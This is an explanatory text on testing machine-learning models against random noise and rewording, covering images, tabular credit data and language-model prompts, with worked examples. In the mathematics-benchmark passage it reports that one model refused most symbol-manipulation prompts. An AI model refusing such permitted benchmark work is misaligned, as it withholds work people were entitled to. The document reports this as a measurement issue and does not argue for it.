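Splitting can miss failures when a model can fail in several ways. Suppose some noise patterns make a car look like a truck and others make it look like a motorcycle. If the first few levels keep only patterns that lead towards "truck", small steps may never reach the patterns that lead to "motorcycle", and the estimate will be too low. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes this problem and proposes levels that preserve samples in several directions.

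The estimate can also be too high. *SCARCE* reports that a traditional version, even with tuned settings, systematically overcounted failures on handwritten digits. An engineer can look for such errors by comparing splitting with plain sampling at a noise level where failures are common. Running the program several times also helps, but all the runs can miss the same region.

Other researchers have tried to make the estimates with less computation or to make them more informative. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) guides the sampling with gradients, which makes it more efficient but unsuitable for black-box models. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use hypothesis tests and warn that approximate methods may overlook critical failures. For models that output a number, such as the bearing-life predictor, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness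 of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a black-box measure that suggests an upper limit on the mean squared error, with high probability.

### Training against random noise

*PRBench* covers 229 models and finds that adversarial training usually protects against random noise better than training on random noise does. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.12, answers stayed correct in 94.9% of trials after adversarial training, 70.5% after training with uniform noise and 47.1% after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

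But these scores leave out pictures that the model gets wrong without noise. The adversarially trained model was right on only 83.8% of clean pictures, compared with 94.2% for the model trained on uniform noise. At the lower noise limit of 0.03, their robustness scores are 99.6% and 99.1%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that the model gets right under noise, leaving out the few it gets right only because of the noise. This share is about 83.5% for the adversarially trained model and 93.3% for the model trained on noise. A toll company with mild sensor noise would therefore make far fewer billing errors with the model trained on noise, even though its robustness score is lower.

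### The assumed distribution of noise

All these estimates depend on the distribution the engineer draws perturbations from. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this distribution is rarely known. They propose searching a set of possible distributions for the one that makes the model fail most often. Their program trains a small network to generate harmful noise within the size limit, then measures how often that noise leaves the model's answers unchanged.

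The table compares their results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with those from *PRBench*, which used a different copy of the model and a higher noise limit:

| Perturbation | Zhang and colleagues, limit 0.12 | Wang and colleagues, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 47.1% | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.6% | 95.3% |
| Laplace noise | 29.8% | 95.1% |
| Noise from the trained network | – | 76.3% |
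| AutoAttack | – | 0.0% |

Within each column, the model and the size limit stay the same. The differences between the three standard kinds of noise may partly reflect their average strength, which can vary even under the same limit. Either way, an engineer told that a model is "robust to random noise within this limit" wouldn't know whether that meant 47% or 30%.

Searching for the most harmful noise distribution reduces the risk of choosing one that is too mild, but the engineer still has to choose which set of distributions to search. If the set has no restrictions, the most harmful distribution always produces an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists, and the result equals robust accuracy.

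The search may also fail to find the most harmful distribution in its set. With one setting, noise that could adapt to each picture left 84.2% of answers correct, while noise that ignored the picture left 73.3%. The adaptive set includes noise that ignores the picture, so its true minimum accuracy can't be higher than 73.3%. The measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the minimum, just as AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

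A wrong assumption matters more when failures are rarer. Suppose that a photograph fails when the combined effect of the noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations in one direction. If the effect is Gaussian, this happens about once in a million trials. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, it happens about eight times in a million. If the effect follows a Laplace distribution with the original standard deviation, it happens about 600 times in a million, because large values are more common.

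The engineer would need millions of recordings from the real camera to check such rare values, for the same reason that plain sampling needs millions of trials. Nobody could check a noise distribution down to a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so a result at that level describes how the model responds to a mathematical noise distribution, not how often the toll station fails.

A low estimate does not rule out failures among inputs that the program never sampled. Webb and colleagues' program stops and reports zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so rarer failures can remain. They also warn that the method may not suit systems that face an effective attacker.

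Zhao adds that researchers have no established method for converting a model's failure rate into a failure rate for the whole system. The toll station could take three photographs of each vehicle and use the majority answer, which would rarely be wrong if the model failed independently on each photograph. But a shaking mast could blur all three, so the engineer has to measure failures per vehicle.

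For the toll station, the engineer could record noise and blur at different temperatures, wind speeds and times of day, and draw perturbations from those recordings. If several distributions fit the recordings, the engineer can repeat the estimate with each one and report the whole range. If that range runs from 1 to 600 failures per million, the company should plan for 600 until it has better measurements.

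## Perturbing the columns of tabular data

An engineer can add the same noise to every pixel of a photograph because all pixels share one scale, but the columns of a table often have different scales. A bank that predicts whether customers will repay a loan might keep one row per customer, with columns for age, income, years in the current job and marital status. Noise of one unit would add a year to the age but only one euro to the income. Marital status is a category, so it can't be changed by a small amount. If the noise changes each column independently, it can also produce an impossible row, such as a customer aged 20 who has spent 25 years in the same job.

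### Numeric columns

Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, treat numeric and non-numeric columns separately. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input column. The researchers work at the US bank Wells Fargo and tested their method on public records of credit-card customers in Taiwan. For a numeric column, they calculate:

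change = b × σ × ε

Here σ is the column's standard deviation, b is the severity, which the researchers call the "budget", and ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, a budget of 5% typically changes them by about €1,000. The researchers set any values that fall outside the column's original range to its minimum or maximum. Whole-number columns such as age need rounding, which cancels any noise below half a unit, so they increased the noise for these columns.

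The noise drawn for different columns follows the correlations in the data. In the Taiwanese records, a customer's six monthly bills tend to be high or low together. If a model uses their average, independent noise on the six bills largely cancels out, and the average changes only about 41% (1 ÷ √6) as much as a single bill. Noise that moves the bills together doesn't cancel out. On the three models that Prakash and colleagues tested, correlated noise changed the predictions 12% to 17% more than independent noise did.

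They also propose "adaptive" noise, which depends on how widely nearby values are spread. For example, a small bill similar to those of thousands of other customers gets less noise than an exceptionally large one.

### Categories

The simplest way to perturb a category is to redraw it at random according to how common each value is. But this treats every change as equally small. Prakash and colleagues instead define the distance between two categories as the difference in their average outcomes, here the share of customers who default. They then divide by the largest distance in the column:

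| Education | Default rate | Distance from "university" |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 25.6% | 0.12 |
| University | 23.5% | 0 |
| Graduate school | 19.7% | 0.21 |
| Others | 7.7% | 0.88 |

The sum of the distances for all categorical columns may not exceed the budget times the number of columns. New combinations of values must also occur in the training data, which rules out, for example, a Sunday that is a working day.

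Their main test has three such columns (sex, education and marital status) and a budget of 0.2, so the limit is 0.6. A customer can move from "university" to "high school" but not to "others". Sex can't change, because its only two values are 1 apart. Customers also can't move between "married" and "single", which are 0.97 apart even though their default rates differ by just 2.3 percentage points. The rates for university and graduate school differ by 3.8 points, but these values are only 0.21 apart because each column has its own scale. An engineer should therefore list the changes that a budget permits before relying on the result. Prakash and colleagues prefer distances based on expert knowledge, when available, and advise against perturbing categories that are closely tied to numeric columns.

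### Changed predictions and lost performance

Prakash and colleagues make 100 perturbed copies of each test row and measure how far the predictions move:

volatility of a row = √(average of (new prediction − original prediction)²)

If a customer's predicted risk is 20% and two perturbed copies give 23% and 16%, the volatility is about 3.5 points. The average over all rows is called the average root perturbed prediction volatility (ArPPV). Like stability, it needs no labels and doesn't show whether the predictions were good.

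For the performance drop, they use the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who pays. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared a generalized linear model (GLM), which adds up weighted inputs, with XGB, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network:

| Model | AUC, training data | AUC, test data | Gap | ArPPV, numeric noise at 5% |
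|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.422 |
| XGB | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.521 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.499 |

The ArPPV values look too large to be changes in probability, so only the comparison between models is informative.

XGB had the largest gap between training and test performance, a common sign of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. Prakash and colleagues perturbed the data to check whether this was a serious problem. Under small numeric noise, XGB was the most volatile model. They traced much of this volatility to one of the monthly bills, where XGB's predicted risk repeatedly rose and fell as the bill grew. When only the categories changed, however, XGB was the most stable model and the neural network the least. With all columns perturbed, the neural network was again the most volatile. XGB lost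 more AUC than the GLM but still had the highest AUC on the perturbed data, and the researchers preferred it.

That is a reasonable choice for these data. It also shows that a model with a large gap is not necessarily the worst under noise. But three models on one dataset can't show how well volatility detects overfitting in general, especially when the ranking depends on which columns change.

### PiML's raw and quantile noise

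Engineers can run a similar test with PiML, an open-access Python toolbox. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions have adopted the toolbox since its launch in May 2022. According to PiML's user guide, *Robustness*, the program perturbs the test rows, scores the new predictions against the original answers and repeats this ten times. The engineer chooses the metric, the columns, the perturbation size λ and one of two kinds of numeric noise.

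"Raw" noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to λ times that of the column. Unlike the Wells Fargo method, it ignores correlations between columns. According to PiML, raw noise can create invalid values in whole-number columns, and its size is hard to choose when a few values are extremely large.

"Quantile" noise avoids both problems. The program replaces each value with its position in the sorted column, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds uniform noise between −λ/2 and λ/2, and converts the result back to a value in the data. The new value always occurs in the column, but it can be far from the original. In an example from the guide, a column contains 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 is at position 0.7. Noise of 0.12 moves it to 0.82, which the program rounds to 0.8, the position of the first 40, so the 3 becomes 40.

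The choice between raw and quantile noise can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Suppose ten customers of the toll company have monthly bills of €10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 200, 500 and 900, with a standard deviation of about €276. Model L marks every bill above €55 for a manual check. Model N marks bills between €300 and €700, a rule it might have learned from a few odd cases. The engineer draws the same noise, +0.1, for every customer. In raw units, this adds 0.1 standard deviations, or about €28, to each bill. In quantiles, it moves every bill except the highest up one place in the list.

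| | Answers changed by raw noise | Answers changed by quantile noise |
|---|---|---|
| Model L | 3 (bills of €30, €40 and €50) | 1 (€50) |
| Model N | 0 | 2 (€200 and €500) |

If all ten original answers were correct and are still correct after the noise is added, Model L loses 30 points of accuracy under raw noise and Model N loses none. Under quantile noise, Model L loses 10 points and Model N loses 20. Raw noise does more damage than quantile noise where the values are crowded, and less where they are far apart. Neither is generally better. An error of about €28 on any bill is a plausible billing fault, but few faults turn €200 into €500.

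In categorical columns, the program redraws each value with probability λ, choosing categories in proportion to their frequency. The redraw can return the original value, so with three categories at 30%, 30% and 40% and λ = 0.3, only about 20% of the values change. H2O Model Validation, another testing tool, charts the share of perturbed values in each column, and its page *Metrics* explains that this share can differ from the chosen perturbation size.

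### Reading the bike-sharing plots

The guide's main example is forecasting how many bikes people will rent in a given hour. Effector's *Bike-Sharing Dataset* describes the data as 17,379 hourly records from 2011 and 2012, with columns for the time, the type of day and the weather.

In PiML's plot, the horizontal axis shows the perturbation size and the vertical axis shows the mean squared error, so a rising curve means worse performance. All ten repetitions use the same test rows, so they give the same result at zero noise. At each larger size, a box summarises their spread, which reflects only the random noise.

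By default, the noise affects every column. A second plot shows the effect of perturbing only "hr" (the hour) and "atemp" (the "feels like" temperature). According to the guide, this should cause a smaller loss. Because the two curves show the effects of different perturbations, an engineer should compare models only on plots that have the same columns perturbed.

A third plot covers the 30% of rows with the largest errors on clean data. Its curve starts higher because of this selection, so how much the error rises matters more than how high it is. These rows aren't necessarily the ones that noise harms most.

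PiML's *Comparison for Regression* plots a GLM and two tree models, XGB2 and XGB7, together. XGB7, presumably the one with the deepest trees, has the lowest error on clean data, but its error rises most under noise, while the GLM's rises only slightly. XGB7 also overfits more than the others across much of the day. Unlike in the Taiwanese study, the model that overfits most here is clearly the one that noise harms most.

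### When a changed answer is right

One objection to such comparisons is that changing a column can change the correct answer, yet PiML still scores predictions against the original one. The hours from 0 to 23 have a standard deviation of about 6.9, so a perturbation size of 0.1 typically moves the time by about 40 minutes. Suppose people rent 400 bikes between 8 and 9 in the morning and 200 in the next hour. If the noise turns 8 into 9, a perfect model lowers its forecast to 200, and the test records an error of 200 bikes. The error of a model that ignored the time wouldn't change. XGB7 may therefore deteriorate partly because it has correctly learned the rush-hour pattern, which a linear model can't fit.

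The original label stays correct if the perturbation represents a recording error. When a clerk types an income of €34,000 instead of €43,000, the customer still earns €43,000 and is just as likely to repay. The model's new answer may be sensible given the wrong figure, but the bank makes a bad decision. A faulty thermometer likewise doesn't change how many people rent bikes, so "atemp" is a better column to perturb than "hr", unless the system's clock is unreliable.

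If the perturbed row represents a different customer who really earns €34,000, the engineer can safely keep the old label only when the change in income is too small to affect it. Otherwise the engineer needs a new label or a metamorphic relation, such as the rule that a higher income must not raise the predicted risk if everything else stays the same. Without either, the engineer can report how much the prediction changed, but can't call the change an error.

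Prakash and colleagues try to separate justified sensitivity from instability by plotting the model's average prediction against one column. A steep but steady rise may be a real effect, such as risk that grows quickly once a customer misses payments. A line that repeatedly changes direction within a small range is more suspicious. Someone still has to judge whether the pattern makes sense.

### Impossible rows

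An impossible row has no correct label, so a model's answer to it can't be right or wrong. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows how such rows distort a test. The researchers used their open-source tool AURORA on a model that detects attacks in network traffic, with 1,000 connections and four columns. Two of the columns are categories, each stored as a series of zeros with a single one marking the active category. HopSkipJump, a search for adversarial perturbations that was developed for images, put values of up to 247,739 in place of these zeros and ones, and changed 81.8% of the model's answers. When the researchers converted its results back into valid categories, 42.9% of the answers changed.

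AURORA reduces the weight of unrealistic rows according to their distance from the originals, which lowered the 81.8% to 0.12%. The search never measured what share of realistic perturbations fool the model, so the 0.12% can't be read as that share. The adjustment also affects AURORA's overall score, where 100 is the most robust. The model scored 83 with the unmodified image methods and 65 with methods adapted to tables. When only the most damaging methods counted, the scores were 73 and 13. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake such a model for a robust one. It would be clearer to discard the invalid rows and report how many valid ones remain.

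Their study concludes that unrealistic rows can make a model seem more vulnerable than it is, whereas *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, finds that ignoring the rules of the data overestimates robustness. Both can happen, because a tester who counts impossible rows as failures underestimates robustness, while one who rejects them without searching among the valid rows overestimates it.

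AURORA's standard of realism is lenient. For this dataset, its distance limit is about 4, and changing both categories of a connection gives a distance of exactly 4, so such a row usually counts in full. The basic validity check also looks at each category separately, so it would accept a UDP connection that ends with a "reset", a signal that exists only in TCP. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between columns to future work. This gap is common. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 38 preserved the format of the columns but only 28 preserved relationships between them.

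### Errors that depend on other columns

Real recording errors also follow patterns. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. For 91% of them, a program could predict from the other columns which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. That score is easy to reach where most values are missing, but the result still makes it doubtful that gaps occur at random.

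Zhu and colleagues describe patterns of errors with a graph that records which columns influence an error. For example, a wage may be missing more often when a patient has no insurance. Their program then searches for the most harmful pattern that the graph and other limits allow. The errors it found severely reduced performance when they affected about 5% of the data, far more than random errors did. They test the whole process, including training, so their results don't show how much the same errors would harm a model that has already been trained.

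Tests of finished models often still use simpler faults. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual rows, adds noise, deletes values, multiplies columns by a constant and replaces categories with "unknown". These faults are plausible, but correlated ones may give different results. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) sets up a fair comparison by using two versions of the noise, one that preserves the correlations between columns and one that removes them, with the same amount of noise in each numeric column in both versions. According to the paper, passing the test shows robustness only to the kind of noise tested.

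Knowledge of the subject can also suggest realistic perturbations. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) used six tables listing the amounts of different gut microbes in each sample. They removed common microbes, changed some amounts to zero and changed some zeros to small amounts. Tabular foundation models learn a new task from example rows supplied with each query. The added zeros harmed these models more than they harmed a random forest, an older method based on decision trees. An engineer who tested only with Gaussian noise could have missed this difference.

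The Python package tab_err lets engineers choose a type of error, the share of a column to alter and another column that the errors depend on. A bank can base these settings on entries its staff later corrected. Each correction shows the wrong value, the right value and the rest of the row. The customer's repayment record remains a valid label.

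## Rewording the input of language models

A typing error in a table changes a customer's data, but one in a sentence usually leaves the meaning intact. Most people read "thakns" as "thanks", and a language model should give the same answer either way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such checks into a general method called CheckList. ISO cites CheckList as an example in its draft standard.

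### CheckList's three kinds of test

The tester first lists the language skills that a task requires, such as handling negation, names and typos. For each skill, the tester then writes up to three kinds of test:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple sentences with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces many of them, including "I didn't love the food."
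- **Invariance tests** change the input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one place name with another.
- **Directional tests** change the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, the tweet should not be rated as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, like the mirrored encounters for collision-avoidance networks, so they need no labels.

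In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services for sentiment analysis, which rates a text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often each service failed:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor." is not negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Invariance: replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
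| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

An invariance test counted as failed only if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services failed 90% to 100% of the time. BERT, a research model, got 84.8% of these sentences wrong, although it got 91.5% of the sentences with negation in a standard test set right.

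These figures are out of date, and even when they were current they did not measure how often the services misread real customers, who seldom write in templates. The evidence for the method itself is better. In a second experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, and those with CheckList's skills and templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the difference is large.

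### What changes with generated answers

A generative language model writes free text in response to a prompt, which contains a question and often instructions, worked examples or answer options. A tester can perturb any of these parts. Suppose the toll company uses such a model as an assistant for drivers and tests it with this question: "A car passes three toll stations and pays €4 at each. How much does the driver pay?"

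| Perturbation | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "A car pases three toll stations" | €12 |
| Paraphrase | "What is the total for a car that pays €4 at each of three toll stations?" | €12 |
| Prompt format | "QUESTION:" instead of "Question –" | €12 |
| Option order | "A) €12, B) €7" becomes "A) €7, B) €12" | B instead of A |
| Altered number | €5 instead of €4 | €15 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "One of the stations opened last year." | €12 |

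If the options change places, the tester has to compare their content, because a model that keeps answering "A" has changed its answer.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

A typo can change the correct answer to a question, for example by turning €14 into €41, whereas blurring a picture of a car doesn't change the correct label. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, therefore keeps all numbers fixed in perturbations that should preserve the answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) similarly adds typos only to the text of the problem and leaves the markers for the answer format unchanged. In programming tasks, it adds typos only to the description of what the program should do. Otherwise, a model might fail because of broken code rather than the misspelt description.

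Paraphrases are harder to check. Golsefid uses a language model to test whether the new text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is. This test isn't enough when the perturbation adds a sentence. For example, adding "Drivers with a pass pay half" would leave the original facts in place but make the answer unclear. A language model acting as a judge therefore also checks that any added text is irrelevant.

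*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires perturbations to preserve the correct answer and the information needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of test set and perturbation. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. All the crucial information remained in 99.8% of the judged cases.

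Rewording specialised text takes more care. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes a medical exam question whose options no longer matched it after the names of diagnostic tests and the terms in the answers were reworded. Two of four models then switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Someone with medical knowledge would have to judge whether the models or the paraphrase caused the errors.

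Golsefid also measures the severity of each perturbation after generating it:

severity = 1 − 2M ÷ T

The severity of a rewording is 1 − 2M ÷ T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. If a 100-character question becomes a 120-character one with 88 characters in common, the severity is 1 − 176 ÷ 220, or 0.2. A paraphrase requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2, which makes robustness curves more trustworthy. However, the measure compares only characters, so extra line breaks can score higher than a subtle change of wording that causes more errors.

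### Scoring free text

A program can score a classifier by comparing labels, but the assistant might word the same answer as "€12", "twelve euros" or "The driver pays €12, not €7." One common rule for maths questions is to take the answer that follows the phrase "The final answer is" or, if the phrase is missing, the last number in the text. This rule would extract 7 instead of 12 from the third answer.

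For multiple-choice questions, some testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer, instead of having the model write one. This avoids the problem of interpreting the wording of a written answer, but the chosen option may differ from what the model would have written.

Many testers now give the question, the correct answer and the model's answer to a second language model, which judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. *Green Shielding* (2026) uses this method for medical questions without their answer options, and compares a sample of the judge's decisions with those of people. Such a comparison should include answers to perturbed prompts, because a judge that is stricter with unusual wording would lower the model's score even if its answers were still correct.

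### The repeated-run baseline

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an identical prompt can produce different answers. The tester therefore has to run the original prompt several times and count only the variation beyond this baseline as an effect of the perturbation:

excess change = share of answers that differ between the original and perturbed prompts − share that differ between two runs of the original prompt

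Suppose the toll company has 200 test questions. Two runs of the original questions give different answers to 24 of them, or 12%. A run with typos added gives different answers from an original run to 36 of them, or 18%. The typos therefore account for six of those 18 percentage points.

The engineer should compare accuracy over repeated runs too. Here are the numbers of correct answers in five runs of each version:

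| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 168 | 172 | 170 | 166 | 174 | 170 |
| With typos | 162 | 158 | 160 | 164 | 156 | 160 |

If the engineer had run each version only once, the measured drop could have been anywhere from 2 questions (166 − 164) to 18 (174 − 156). The mean score drops by 10 questions, or five percentage points. Each row has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the standard error of the difference between the means is √(3.2² ÷ 5 + 3.2² ÷ 5), or about 2.0 questions. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. A claim about other questions would need a wider interval, as it did for photographs.

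The excess change can miss a change in accuracy. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly in half of its runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other half. Two runs on the original question then give different answers half the time. If typos make the assistant give that wrong answer every time, the original and perturbed answers also differ half the time. The excess change is therefore zero, although accuracy has fallen from 50% to zero.

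A baseline of repeated runs is still needed when the model's randomness is set to its minimum, because some variation remains. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures this variation, using the same 150 tasks for five reruns and four rewordings, and warns that results may vary more in ordinary use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting every run's score along with the mean and standard deviation. Many studies still use one run, probably because three cost about three times as much.

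### Is it the content or just the wording?

Repeated runs can show that a change to the prompt had an effect, but not which aspect of the change caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence that the model treats men and women differently.

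They therefore compare each targeted change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. The match matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. When a small Llama model judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

In another medical test, Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of a change, a decision and a model. In 14 of them, the change had an effect larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of these 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The test used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. But the method easily detected the large effect expected when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male.

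The right baseline depends on the claim. The toll company needs only repeated runs of the same prompt to claim that typos make the assistant's answers worse, but it also needs a comparison with harmless rewordings to claim that the assistant treats drivers with foreign names differently.

### Prompt formats and GSM-Symbolic

In one of two early studies that made many researchers doubt language models' scores, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed details of the prompt's format, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the median difference between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points. The largest difference came from a single task, so the median is a better guide to the usual effect.

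To build a test set called GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems, into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Golsefid reports that, in a further test, adding a single clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

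Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models, all open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). The 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions and so are not independent, which is why the researchers used a statistical model that gives each question its own level of difficulty. In this analysis, only eight of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have been affected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

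The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question with the numbers 12 and 300 scores 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. After they allowed for this score, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When another model, phi-2, wrote a short program instead of calculating the answer itself, its drop disappeared too, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic and not with working out the steps.

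This weakens the original conclusion considerably. All the models answered the same 100 original questions, so a consistent drop could mean that the originals were easier. The re-evaluation covers the altered names and numbers but not the added clauses, and only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Results on recent models

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the perturbations into four categories and recorded the largest drop in each. The table shows these drops in percentage points, averaged over the six sets:

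| Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 9.42 |
| Added characters around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 21.61 |
| Added context, such as emotional phrases | 1.56 | 4.75 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.00 |

The two commercial models handled added characters far better than the small Llama model, but GPT-5 was hardly better than Llama with damaged words. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the table doesn't show how it performs with longer reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. For the most harmful changes to words, it reduced the average drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

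Small values in the table mean little because each value is for the worst perturbation in its category, and each test ran only once. If five harmless perturbations each shifted the score at random with a standard deviation of one point, the worst would lower it by about 1.2 points on average. Random variation of this size would not explain the drops of 6 to 9 points for damaged words.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate what share of the variation in a model's results comes from perturbations instead of from the difficulty of the questions. If p is the share of versions of one question that the model answers correctly, and P is its accuracy over all questions and versions, then:

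brittleness = average of p(1 − p) over all questions ÷ [P(1 − P)]

Brittleness was about 50% for most open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones, but these figures are easy to misread. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly in every version, a third in half of the versions and a fourth never. Its brittleness is 27%. If it learns to answer the fourth question correctly every time, its brittleness rises to 57%, although its answers are no less stable. The performance drop is therefore a safer basis for comparing models.

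*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multi-turn science tasks with 13 types of perturbation. The perturbations still lowered average accuracy from 88.7% to 83.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 92.7% to 88.1%. None of the studies discussed here tested models newer than these, so their figures may not apply to later releases.

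Results on mathematics vary widely with the perturbation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so much of its drop came from refusals rather than faulty mathematics. A toll company would learn more from a test with ordinary typos, because drivers don't write to it in scrambled text.

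*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives more natural examples. On one problem, rephrasing reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and on another, typos reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, so they show that large drops occur but not how often. Small samples can also give opposite results. In *INDUCTION* (2026), renaming the symbols in 30 logic problems lowered Gemini 3's score by two problems, from 40.0% to 33.3%, and raised GPT-5.2's by two, from 66.7% to 73.3%.

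The medical evidence in these studies comes mostly from older or smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1, so a hospital that wants to use a current model would have to run its own test.

Golsefid's test is also useful because it includes questions that have no answer. It turns the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 perturbed versions. All four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did badly on questions with an impossible premise. They calculated an answer when they should have pointed out the problem, a failure that an ordinary stability test would not reveal.

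### Does the fault lie in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and answer formats. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a language model judged them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

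Model rankings also became more consistent. For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, and its results were almost the same as the judge's. This supports the view that careless scoring caused the inconsistency elsewhere.

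However, the comparison on ARC-Challenge changes both how the model answers and how its answers are scored. The old method uses the model's probabilities, while the new one evaluates an answer the model writes. The result shows that the old method is a poor guide to written answers, but it doesn't separate scoring errors from differences between the two ways of answering.

People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues consider this high, but the wording made a difference for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it made a difference for 48%. Average accuracy can hide such changes, as it did for Model B at the toll station. They probably matter more to a driver who gets a wrong answer because of how they phrased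 the question than to a researcher who ranks models.

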